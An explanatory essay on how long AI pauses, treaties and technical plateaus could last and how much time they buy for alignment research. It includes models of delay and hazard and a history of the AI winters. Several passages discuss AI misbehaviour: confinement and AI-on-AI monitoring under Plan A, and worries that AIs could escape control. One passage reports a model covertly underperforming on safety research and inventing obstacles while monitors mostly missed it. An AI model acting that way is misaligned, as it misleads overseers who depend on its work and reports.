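A lead for defence differs from the other defeaters because the work done while it lasts strengthens defence further. If the lead grew until attackers had no realistic way to catch up, it would become the secure state. AI would also keep improving, so researchers could use the best systems to speed up their work, and μ might be higher than under any other defeater. But attackers would get better systems too. Cappelen and colleagues expect periods under oversight when safety falls behind capability, and such periods would also threaten a defensive lead.

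### When the two times are linked

The formula treats L and T as independent, but the same causes can affect both. Faster AI progress could bring a secure state sooner by helping alignment research, and also end a treaty sooner by making cheating more rewarding. If it doubled both rates, the chance of success would still be 41%, though the outcome would probably be settled in half the time.

Good relations between the great powers would make a treaty last longer and research go faster. Suppose a cooperative world and a hostile one are equally likely. In the cooperative world, the treaty lasts twice as long and the work goes twice as fast as in the example, so the chance of success is 74%. In the hostile world, the treaty lasts half as long and the work goes half as fast, so the chance is 15%. The average, 44%, is close to the original figure but far from the chance in either world. Finding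 out early which world we are in would be very useful, since a hostile one would need a different plan.

More directly, progress on safety could end the defeater. As researchers approached a solution, governments might decide that the remaining danger was small and lift the ban a few years too soon. If this lost a quarter of the races that would otherwise be won, the chance of success would fall from 41% to 31%. Agreeing in advance on a strict condition for lifting the ban would make this mistake less likely. A series of failed alignment methods could have the opposite effect and frighten governments into keeping the ban longer.

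Similar links matter in the four-layer model. Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that if we have no reason to favour one outcome over another, the relations between the layers make the probability of doom higher than it might first appear. For instance, an AI able to defeat oversight might also be good at hiding that alignment had failed.

### One defeater after another

No single defeater has to last for the whole of T. Suppose that when the treaty in the example ended, another defeater with the same hazard rate immediately replaced it, and the work continued at the same speed. Each defeater would have a 59% chance of ending before security arrived, so the chance of success would be 1 − 0.59², or about 66%. A third defeater, following the second, would raise it to 80%. Two defeaters that both ran from the start would give only 57%, because the second could end before anyone needed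 it.

These figures assume that the second defeater is certain to be ready when the first ends. If there were only an even chance of that, the chance of success would be 54%. The second usually has to be prepared while the first still holds. A technical plateau, for instance, would be a good time to negotiate a treaty, because countries would lose little by giving up systems that nobody can build. A chokepoint would be a good time to record where all the advanced chips are, which inspectors would need to know later.

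One event could also end several defeaters together. For example, discovering a way to train very capable AI on a few ordinary chips would end a technical plateau, let people evade a treaty that limits large training runs, and make control of the most advanced chips much less useful. This would be a common-mode failure in the original engineering sense. A sequence of defeaters is therefore more reliable if they depend on different things. For instance, a treaty that relies on limiting computing power could be followed by biological defences that would work however cheap AI became.

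## How long would a pause have to last to make advanced AI safe?

The example above assumed a median of 15 years to reach a secure state. Published estimates range from a year or two to more than three centuries, and most are judgements made without any calculation.

Much of the disagreement comes down to how fast safety research works and how much risk people will accept at the end. Suppose that building superintelligence today would carry a risk p₀ of catastrophe, that research lowers this risk at a steady rate r, and that people resume development once it has fallen to p. The pause then has to last

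T = ln(p₀ / p) / r

A pause would have to last 1.7 years to cut the risk from 50% to 1% if research removed 90% of the remaining risk each year. It would have to last 5.6 years if research removed 50% a year, 37 years at 10% and 389 years at 1%. So two people who agree on today's risk and the acceptable level can still disagree about the length of the pause by a factor of more than two hundred. These figures assume that research removes the same share of the remaining risk every year, but progress could stall or come suddenly.

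### Decades, or more than three centuries

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a draft treaty designed for a halt that could last decades. They point out that developers have not yet solved problems much easier than aligning a superintelligence. Carefully worded requests can still get leading models to break their developers' rules, and the models sometimes cheat on tasks or lie. They expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. These points suggest that a lot of work remains, but not how many years it would take. Someone who expects AI assistants to do most of that work could agree with every point and still hope that a short pause would be enough.

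Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a global ban on advanced AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), think the number of years matters less than the chance to make mistakes and try again. In *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, on the book's website, they say that a hundred years would probably be enough to align artificial superintelligence (ASI) if humanity could retry as often as it liked. But they think even three hundred years would very likely end in agreement on a wrong theory if researchers couldn't observe what happens when an AI gets radically smarter. They compare this to astronomy, where scholars agreed that the Sun circled the Earth until Galileo's telescope showed moons circling Jupiter. With superintelligence, the event that disproved the accepted theory could kill everyone.

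They expect r to drop to almost nothing once researchers have learned what weaker systems can teach them, while the risk is still high, after which extra centuries would add little. But alignment researchers are better placed than astronomers before the telescope, because they can build misaligned models that are too weak to do much harm and check whether their methods detect the problem. The main question is how much of what they learn this way would still hold for a far more capable system.

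Even Yudkowsky and Soares may not want the ban to be permanent. Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and with help from genetically engineered geniuses.

### A decade, with AI doing the research

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, gives the most detailed timetable. In its scenario, built around a recommendation called Plan A, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Without the deal, a race would have produced it in 2030.

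They let AI development continue during those ten years. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes the stages in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the early 2030s, companies train stronger models in monitored data centres, under a limit on capability that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s, they stop at about the level of the best human experts and set billions of these AIs to work on alignment. Around 2040, if people have become very sure that the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs control over the most dangerous decisions, such as whether to use nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows soon after.

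Until then, safety depends mainly on confinement. The AIs run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. Other AIs, from different companies and countries, watch everything these AIs do and report anything suspicious to people. Alexander says none of this would hold a true superintelligence, so the stop has to come before one exists.

The timetable is based more on the deal's weaknesses than on any estimate of how hard alignment is. Alexander gives several reasons to finish within a decade or two: the deal could fall apart, a secret project using hidden chips might succeed after somewhat more than ten years, cheaper computing would make cheating easier, and other dangers such as nuclear war would continue. These are reasons to think that L, the life of the defeater, is short, but they are not evidence that T, the time the work needs, is shorter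 than L. Alexander says that superintelligence comes so soon after the handover only to keep the story moving. He thinks that if the trusted AIs reported that they needed until 2100, people should give them that long.

One objection is that the middle stage could not last. A commenter on Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) argued that millions of AIs at the level of top experts would escape political control within a few years, whatever the rules. A co-writer of Plan A replied that all legal AI research would be open to inspection, and that a secret project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that leading companies had before the deal. The co-writer gave such a project about a 10% chance of producing AI better than top experts before 2040 without anyone noticing. This is a good answer to the worry about people cheating, but it is less relevant to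 what the permitted AIs might do together. Plan A relies on years of successful confinement to guard against that.

Under Plan S, for shutdown, nobody trains stronger models. Some of its supporters hope to gain more than 25 years. The AI Futures Project considers it a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan A. In the version the project prefers, the world stops, spends several years planning a safe way forward, and then resumes.

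In the online discussion of the scenario, one commenter proposed using the 25 years to make humans more intelligent, since smarter people might solve alignment or find a way to avoid needing superintelligence. Another participant, replying for the project, thought it almost impossible to raise the whole world's intelligence by three standard deviations (45 IQ points) within 30 years, and still very unlikely within 60. A small group of exceptional researchers could come sooner, but some of them might use their talents to build superintelligence faster.

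### A year or two

Gan reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in 2026 that slowing the growth of AI capabilities could gain a year or two for alignment research, testing and the study of what happens inside models. This is an estimate of the time available, and it doesn't establish whether that would be enough.

The time could be shorter still. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) suggests that if no global pause is possible, careful companies could wait until they are about to build superintelligence, then spend whatever lead they have over less careful rivals on alignment, with help from their most advanced AIs. The lead might be two months or six. Alexander calls this plan dangerous and would much prefer a worldwide pause, hopefully lasting decades.

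Gan's model shows what would have to be true for a delay of a year or so to work. The clock starts when AI can fully automate software engineering, and it stops when AI dominates top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months. At each moment the hazard of losing control of AI for ever is

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard) × exp(−S)

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard of the current model and of every later one.

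In Gan's scenario the calculation goes as follows.

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month. At that rate, catastrophe would arrive after about eleven days on average.
2. The regulator's limit is 0.0492 a month, which is 57 times lower. S therefore has to reach ln 57, or about 4.05, which amounts to 5.8 halvings.
3. A company that spends its usual 5% of computing power on safety removes 8.3% of later hazard each month. Spending all of it on safety, twenty times as much, makes learning only 2.74 times as fast because of diminishing returns. One halving then takes 2.9 months.
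4. Reaching 4.05 takes at least 17.2 months.

Those 17.2 months leave no computing power for developing the final model, so any real plan needs longer. Gan allows 30 months in total, the original 18 plus the 12 that a rival would need to catch up. One policy that fits is to give customers no computing power throughout, spend the first year entirely on safety research, and then follow the original development path a year late. By then development needs only an eighth of the computing power, and the rest goes to safety research.

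If safety research is only 69% as productive as Gan's central assumption, this policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. Full-speed development leaves a 75% chance even under the central assumption.

Gan says these inputs are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which also puts the risk under strict regulation at 40%. To set the productivity of safety research, Gan treats that regulation as a 12-month pause and calculates how productive the research would have to be to lower the risk to 40%. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard.

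The answer depends heavily on that number. If research were half as productive, the minimum would be 34 months instead of 17.2, and if it were a tenth as productive, more than 14 years. Nobody has measured this productivity, and a tenth is not an outlandish guess, so the same model can support a pause of one year or of well over a decade.

Gan also assumes at first that everything researchers learn from early models protects people from later ones. If half of that knowledge lost its value as models improved, the policy would fail even at the central value for productivity. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect much more than half of it to lose its value.

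### The case for a short pause

Bostrom asks when waiting stops being worthwhile, and often finds that it stops early. His central premise is that only people alive today count, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. On this view, extinction is as bad as the deaths of everyone now living, and the loss of later generations does not make it any worse.

In the basic model, people have 40 years left to live on average, so 2.5% of them die each year (m₀ = 1/40). If superintelligence goes well, it cures ageing and they live another 1,400 years on average (m₁ = 1/1400). If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. The expected number of years left, if launch comes after t years, is

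E(t) = (1 − exp(−m₀t)) / m₀ + exp(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀exp(−rt)) / m₁

The first part counts the years people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living to see the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. E is largest at

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If this is zero or negative, launching immediately is best. The table gives Bostrom's results for several starting risks. The last column, calculated from the formula, gives the risk that remains when the delay ends.

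| Fall in risk per year of research | Start at 5% | Start at 20% | Start at 50% | Start at 80% | Risk left after waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no delay | no delay | no delay | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | no delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1% |

Delays are short when research is fast, because the work is soon done. Unless the danger is extreme, they are also short when research is slow, because people would die of old age while waiting for very little extra safety.

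As the last column shows, when research removes 10% of the risk each year, the best time to launch is when there is still a 19% chance that the AI will kill everyone. Another year of work would cut that risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and about four-fifths of them would have survived the launch, so waiting would, on average, lose about as many lives as it saved.

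The best delay can be much longer for someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival. Suppose the only downside of waiting is a 0.1% yearly chance of some other existential catastrophe, and that a successful launch ends that danger. If the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 29 years instead of 8 months, with the same assumptions about AI, and the remaining risk is below 1%. Bostrom leaves this impersonal view for later work, but cites his earlier finding that very long delays can be best on that view if they reduce existential risk.

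Bostrom also considers when a pause should happen. Researchers may learn fastest once they have a nearly finished system to study, so in one version of the model, risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for 3.6 months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. The best pause at that stage is 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5%, 1.3 years for 20% and 6.3 years for 80%. These pauses end exactly when Bostrom assumes progress slows, so their lengths mostly reflect the assumed phases. A more robust conclusion is that if late research is much more productive, it can make sense to reach that stage quickly and pause there.

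Critics mostly attack the premise. They point out that many people alive today want their grandchildren to flourish and humanity to continue, which a count of their own life-years leaves out. Bostrom replies in part that concern for the young might be balanced by concern for elderly relatives who cannot wait, but this doesn't address the wish for humanity to survive. Critics also say the model omits fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI.

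Another objection is that ordinary medical research might extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would justify longer delays. He thinks a 50-year wait might make sense if people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years. He also says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### Can research advance without stronger models?

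If r depends on having the newest models, a pause could slow the work it was meant to allow. Nora Belrose made this argument in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), saying that alignment researchers need feedback from experiments on capable systems. She described the years before large language models as a kind of pause, in which these researchers produced a lot of theory but little of practical use.

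The argument that a pause would leave researchers with too little to study was stronger in 2023, when AI systems could do much less on their own. Today's models carry out long tasks and sometimes cheat or lie while doing so, which gives researchers real examples of the behaviour they want to prevent. They could study these examples for years without running out of questions, but it would still be unclear whether the answers applied to much stronger models.

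Some people reply that the most important work doesn't need new models. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, a commenter argued that theoretical research of the kind done at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has almost no use for large amounts of computing power, and probably won't for a few more decades. A halt wouldn't affect such work. But its value depends on theory being reliable without tests, and Yudkowsky and Soares, like Belrose, distrust untested theories. They still want a ban because they think the decisive test could be fatal.

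Gan's model gives some idea of how much the timing of a pause matters. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the 18 months and half of early knowledge loses its value, a 12-month pause works best when it starts in month 9. The risk of catastrophe is then 27%, compared with 30% if the pause starts immediately and 75% without a pause. If research becomes more productive but early knowledge keeps its value, starting immediately is still best. These totals don't show that the hazard may exceed the regulator's monthly limit while the regulator waits for better models to study.

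### Can AI shorten the work?

Plan A's timetable depends on AIs doing most of the research, and Alexander imagines them contributing tens of billions of researcher-years. According to Gan, Amodei is also hopeful, because safety researchers who work with current models get much more done than their predecessors could. If Alexander and Amodei are right, r could be much higher than human researchers have ever achieved, and a decade might be plenty.

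More research doesn't shorten the work in proportion, though. In Gan's model, half of normal learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of the computing power devoted to it. If that rule held for a thousand times as much research, learning would be only about 16 times as fast. Even so, fifty years of work would take about three.

It is harder to say whether people could trust the results. An AI that wanted to escape control would have a reason to do poor alignment research, and an AI that merely wanted approval might produce work that looked better than it was. Alexander accepts that this is a bootstrapping problem, so in Plan A the confined AIs first help make themselves trustworthy enough to do the rest of the research.

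OpenAI reported a real case of this problem in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). Its staff had seen the GPT-6 Astra model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during some safety research. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 16% of the graded items when OpenAI framed the work as capabilities research, and about 10% when OpenAI framed it as safety research. The model did not disclose the weaker work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

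As a rough illustration, suppose all safety research slowed by the same proportion. The minimum of 17.2 months in Gan's scenario would grow to about 27, and the policy of a year's safety work followed by normal development would exceed the regulator's limit. Wasted time may not be the worst effect. Researchers may give up a good method because a model secretly tested it badly, or lift the pause believing they know more than they do because a model secretly did a bad job of looking for flaws.

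Automated research may still work. OpenAI found essentially no gap in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and linked Astra's drop to the model's ethical doubts. For many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, OpenAI says that openly refusing would arguably have been right. But it also reports that the gap grew during training and that it did not find the exact cause, so a more capable model won't necessarily be a more useful safety researcher.

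Some of the work may also be hard to check, even when the AI is honest. Before handing over control, people have to decide what values the AIs should have, and no experiment gives the answer. One contributor to *AI 2040* agrees that making AIs good enough at philosophy may be very difficult, and wishes the team had thought about it more carefully.

### A halt or a long slowdown?

A complete halt avoids the danger of building stronger AIs for as long as it holds. A slowdown carries some of that danger, but it also gives researchers better AI assistants and better systems to study. Which is better depends mainly on how long the agreement would last and how safely people could use the stronger AIs.

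The race formula from the previous section can be used to compare a halt with a slowdown. Suppose the work takes a median of 30 years under a halt and 10 years under a slowdown, when AI can help. Both figures are invented. If the treaty has the same 48% chance of ending within ten years as before, the world has a 26% chance of reaching a secure state before the treaty ends under the halt, and a 51% chance under the slowdown. The slowdown is better unless the stronger AIs have more than a 49% chance of causing a catastrophe along the way.

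If the treaty instead has only a 1% yearly chance of ending, the halt succeeds 70% of the time and the slowdown 87%, so the slowdown is better only if its added risk is below 20%. Waiting is less dangerous under a durable treaty, so there is less reason to risk using powerful AI assistants. Mowshowitz attributes similar reasoning to the AI Futures Project, which he says chose Plan A over Plan S because it expects any agreement to become unstable over time.

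The comparison makes the slowdown look better than it is in one way, because it treats all failures as equally bad. If the treaty collapsed halfway through Plan A, the world would have much stronger AIs than if it collapsed during a halt, and more data centres in which to improve them.

A contributor to the discussion of *AI 2040* suggested an intermediate plan, which would keep computing power scarce while letting research into better methods continue. The contributor thinks this alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many possible futures. Researchers would get somewhat better models over time, but would have fewer copies to work with.

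### Deciding when to stop waiting

Scher and colleagues would have the halt last until researchers have solved the critical problems of alignment and governments have put proper protection in place against the catastrophic risks. They set no end date. These aims are sensible, but a treaty body would have to turn them into tests that rival governments could apply in the same way.

Plan A would let people hand some powers to AIs at the level of top experts once they are very sure that those particular systems are aligned. Superintelligence could be built only after people have an alignment method that will provably work on much smarter systems. The world would gain some protection before meeting this harder condition, making the rest of the wait less dangerous.

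Gan's limit on the monthly hazard is more precise, but outside assessors would have to estimate the hazard, and no instrument measures it. Bostrom thinks permission based on safety standards might in theory be better than an outright ban, but he doubts that regulators could write sensible safety criteria precisely enough.

He also models imperfect tests, assuming that a system's chance of failing each test equals its chance of causing catastrophe. Suppose inspectors run five such tests on an unchanged system. A system with a 10% risk passes all five 59% of the time, and one with a 20% risk does so 33% of the time, so passing all five does little to distinguish them. A system with an 80% risk would pass all five only about once in three thousand attempts. Tests like these could keep people from launching a very dangerous system, but they could not confirm that the risk had fallen to 1%.

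A condition for ending a pause might never be met if it is too strict or too vague. Bostrom warns that a temporary pause could turn into a permanent ban because the downsides of launching are immediate and the benefits are further away, so officials postpone the launch each time the question comes up. The people in charge may also usually be healthy enough to wait another few decades, and by then others like them will have replaced them.

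## How long could a technical plateau last?

A technical plateau, unlike a pause, ends without anyone deciding that it should, and nobody can extend it if it is ending too soon. How long it lasts depends on whether developers lack resources, lack an idea, or have reached a limit that neither money nor ingenuity can remove.

### What would end it

In a resource plateau, developers know how to build a stronger model but can't get enough electricity, chips, data or money. It ends when somebody pays for more, so it lasts roughly as long as construction takes. According to *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years, and a data centre that Meta is building, with more than 1.5 gigawatts of power, will take four or five. A collapse in investment could last longer, but cheaper chips would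 eventually make up for it. If the price of computing halved every three years, for instance, a training run that costs $100 billion today would cost $10 billion in ten years and $1 billion in twenty.

In an idea plateau, extra computing power stops helping because the method lacks something, such as a way for a model to keep learning after its training ends. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, describes a stall of this kind, in which existing methods reach fundamental limits and nobody finds an innovation as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A discovery would end such a plateau. It could come in any month and from a small group, and there may be no advance sign of it, as there is when a power station is being built.

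A limit of principle would make dangerous AI impossible however much people spent or discovered. Only this could make a plateau permanent.

### Is there a limit of principle below the level of danger?

One argument for such a limit is that the idea of ever more intelligent machines makes no sense. As Cappelen and colleagues explain it, intelligence includes learning, reasoning, language and creativity, and these may not add up to a single quantity that can keep rising. AI could then beat people at many separate tasks without being more intelligent overall. Cappelen and colleagues mention Bostrom's answer, which is to imagine a mind that thinks the same thoughts as a human, but a trillion times faster. Even if the argument is right, it offers little safety, because an AI that can design a pathogen or break into a weapons system is dangerous whether or not it is more intelligent than people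 overall.

Another argument comes from mathematics. In the 1970s, researchers found that many central problems in AI, including planning and reasoning, were NP-complete or harder, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Those results still hold, but they concern the hardest cases. People plan well enough without solving every case, and machines can too.

Some experts think current models mostly memorise their training data and fill in the gaps, which would limit what they can do. Hobbs and colleagues cite evidence that the models also form and combine abstract concepts. Even if the sceptics are right, this is a weakness of present methods that a better method could remove.

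The strongest evidence against a limit in principle is the human brain, a physical system that already has human-level abilities. Millions of AIs at that level might be enough for a catastrophe, so a limit that prevented one would have to keep computers from doing something brains can do. It would also have to allow what AI has already done. In Epoch AI's *AI in 2040*, a recorded discussion, one participant would not have been very surprised to see AI solve the Riemann hypothesis within five years. The mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI, Claude, proved it in November 2026. In Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Alpöge says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". A limit could still exist in some other ability, such as learning from months of messy experience, but nobody has given a reason why computers can't do that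 in principle.

Progress may also stop too late to help. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British Government Office for Science, includes two futures in which progress slows. It warns that even without dramatic improvements, AI could cause significant harm, for example through cyberattacks or systems operating outside human control. A plateau that began today would therefore only partly block some routes to catastrophe.

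### The AI winters

AI has had two slumps, known as AI winters. In popular accounts, the first lasted from 1974 to 1980 and the second from 1987 to some time between 1993 and 2000.

The AI winter of the 1970s followed a 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill, which opposed funding Britain's more ambitious AI research. That year, the US Congress also stopped the Pentagon's research agency from funding work without a direct military purpose. But Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, argues in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the field as a whole kept growing. A few famous laboratories lost funding, but AI spread to many other universities, and membership of the field's main American special interest group rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978.

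Large-scale funding for AI returned in the early 1980s because of excitement about expert systems, which apply hundreds of hand-written rules, and fear that Japan would take the lead in computing. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes the crash that followed. The computer maker DEC boasted that two such systems saved it more than $40 million a year, but by 1989 it had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, which few other companies could afford. The Pentagon gave up on its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987, and start-ups ran out of customers.

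Haigh counts this slump as two decades long. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and recovered fully only in the early 2010s, according to *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM. The slump ended in 2012 with AlexNet, a neural network that easily won an image-recognition competition. Yet backpropagation, the method for training such networks, had appeared in *Nature* in 1986. Researchers had the central idea before the slump began, but they lacked the data and computing power to make much use of it.

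AI research continued to advance during the winter. By about 1992, language researchers had largely replaced hand-written rules with statistical methods that IBM had developed before the winter began, and they had assembled a huge collection of text for training. Other researchers developed methods for reasoning with probabilities and convolutional networks, which find significant features in images with less human guidance. Processors and storage also quickly got cheaper, and graphics chips later let AlexNet's makers do many calculations at once cheaply.

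AI researchers had long disagreed about whether the field lacked ideas or computing power. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, the roboticist Hans Moravec recalls that John McCarthy, a founder of the field, thought existing computers were fast enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs. McCarthy joked that it would take "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take a trillion operations a second, about a million times what AI researchers had. AlexNet suggests that both were partly right. So an idea plateau can end when hardware becomes good enough for an old idea that most people have dismissed.

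### How long, then?

Two AI slumps lasted about 6 years (1974–1980) and 25 years (1987–2012). Two endings in 31 years give a hazard of about 6.5% a year, coincidentally the same as for the treaty in the earlier example. With only two cases, an average length anywhere between 7 and 87 years would fit reasonably well, and Haigh would count only one of the two. These were also slumps in money and attention, during which research continued. Today far more people would be looking for the missing idea, with AI to help them, though researchers may already have found the easier ideas.

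A permanent plateau would look much like a long temporary one. The table shows how confident people should be that a plateau is permanent after a given number of years without progress. It assumes that a plateau has begun and that, unless a limit of principle caused it, the plateau has a 6.5% chance of ending each year.

| Initial chance of a limit of principle | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
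|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 4% | 21% | 87% |
| 5% | 9% | 16% | 58% | 97% |
| 20% | 32% | 48% | 87% | 99% |

Somebody who started with a 5% credence that the plateau was permanent should still think, after twenty years of failure, that it will probably end, though most people would have stopped worrying long before then.

### Why progress can come back faster

*The big freeze* (Moravec, 1998) describes an earlier plateau. From 1960 to 1990, a typical AI program ran on a computer that performed about a million instructions a second. Faster computers were available to anyone who could pay for them, and prices were dropping sharply. But funding was falling and had to cover more machines, so researchers bought cheaper computers instead of faster ones. Chess programs were an exception because computer companies lent chess programmers their most powerful machines. Prices stopped falling in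 1990, and from then on the power available to each program doubled every year. According to *AI's Sudden Boil*, it had grown a thousandfold by 2000.

The same could happen after an idea plateau. Suppose one lasts ten years, and the computing power that developers can afford doubles every two years. By the end they can afford 32 times as much, but they haven't trained larger models because those weren't any better. Once somebody finds the missing idea, developers might use all of that computing power within two years. Training compute would then grow nearly sixfold a year, compared with about fourfold in recent years, even though hardware improved slowly throughout the plateau.

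New methods can also spread quickly once they work. In 2009, the neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton and two graduate students took a few months to match a speech system that Microsoft had worked on for more than a decade.

A resource plateau wouldn't leave spare chips, but researchers might use the time to invent methods they couldn't yet test at full scale. Progress wouldn't always be faster after a plateau, though. If investors gave up on AI for twenty years, chip factories might close and experienced engineers would move to other work.

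### Has a plateau begun?

As of December 2026, capabilities are still rising quickly. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out unfamiliar environments that people can solve. When the test launched in March 2026, leading models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026). By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

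The Government Office for Science also cites METR, an evaluation group that measured how long a person would need for the software tasks that models complete about half the time. That time rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling roughly every three months. *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that METR also evaluated Anthropic's research and found that the pace of progress doubled between October 2025 and October 2026. The public version of METR's report leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

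In February 2026, using evidence up to October 2025, Hobbs and colleagues could not rule out a plateau at about the level AI had then reached. That plateau did not happen, but AI could still plateau at a higher level.

The total computing power of newly sold AI chips is also doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined limits from electricity, chips, data and unavoidable delays inside the training process. It concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times what GPT-4 used, would probably be feasible by 2030. Electricity looks like the tightest constraint. If trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 will need 9 gigawatts of power and 2 million chips, and will cost $200 billion, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*.

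This growth can't continue for long after that. Anthropic's spending on computing reached an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and is growing fourfold a year. At that pace it would exceed $2.5 trillion in late 2029, far more than any company earns today. *Slowdown After 2028*, a post on an AI forum, argues that computing power will grow more slowly from about then, while natural text for training runs short.

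A financial crash could bring the slowdown forward. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, says a long-running Stanford study concludes that scaling is hitting limits and that AI "is not yet paying its way". But computing power might keep growing even after a crash. The forum comment *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* estimates that models in 2031 will use 200 to 400 times as much computing power as those in use when it was written, and that a burst bubble might cut this by a factor of three, to roughly 70 to 130 times as much.

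Developers can also get around a shortage of one resource by relying more on another. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text after initial training but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027.

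### What the sceptics expect

Some people think these measurements exaggerate what AI can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's tests with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The forecasts imply that models can reliably complete tasks 33 times as long as those they complete inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those inside Google.

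A factor of 33 is only about five doublings. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, reports that METR's task lengths doubled every 135 days in 2025 and every 210 days over the longer run. If tasks inside companies grew at those rates, real work would be two or three years behind the forecasts. The delay could be longer, because Naam finds that the gap is widening.

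O'Shei doubts that AI will speed up its own development without limit. Engineers with AI assistants can write and debug code much faster, but testing an idea still takes chips, electricity and good data. These requirements are a reason to expect slower progress, though not a permanent stop.

Many forecasters also expect a longer wait. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform all but the best tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records). The institute polled them in April and May, before the results on ARC-AGI-3 and the Riemann hypothesis. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026),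 the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation, but also gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029.

These forecasts fit slow and steady progress as well as a plateau, and they don't support a permanent plateau. If dangerous AI arrived with full automation, the world would have roughly 14 to 24 years to prepare under these forecasts. But it could arrive sooner, because AI could do great harm before it can do every job.

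### A plateau that nobody uses

Cappelen and colleagues say that if a strong technical plateau is coming, safety research should concentrate on less dramatic risks, such as misinformation and people losing abilities because they rely on AI. That advice makes sense only if the plateau is permanent, and people would need decades of evidence to know whether it was.

Built In's *What Is AI Winter?* argues that a winter gives regulators and the public "a little bit of breathing room", but interest in AI tends to disappear along with the hype. After the 1980s boom, AI research grants became harder to get, which left fewer opportunities for graduate students and young researchers. Safety research could suffer even more, because donors and governments fund it largely out of fear of what comes next. Under a ban, governments would at least have to keep explaining why it is necessary.

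With the same figures as in the treaty example, the race formula gives a 41% chance of reaching a secure state before the plateau ends. If complacency slowed the work to a quarter of its speed, the chance would be 15%. An unused plateau could leave the world worse prepared than before if progress resumed at a faster pace after many people who understood the dangers had left the field. Funders could reduce that risk by setting aside money now to support safety research for twenty years, whatever happened to the rest of AI.

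## How fast do better algorithms and cheaper chips weaken limits on computing power?

Discoveries can end a technical plateau, and they also weaken a legal limit on training compute. Algorithmic efficiency keeps rising, so even if everybody obeyed a ban on large training runs, the best legal model after twenty years could be far more capable than the best one at the start.

Researchers measure the rise in efficiency with the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old methods would need to match the new ones. If the gain multiplies by g every year, the time before a training run can match one that uses F times as much compute today is

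t = ln F / ln g

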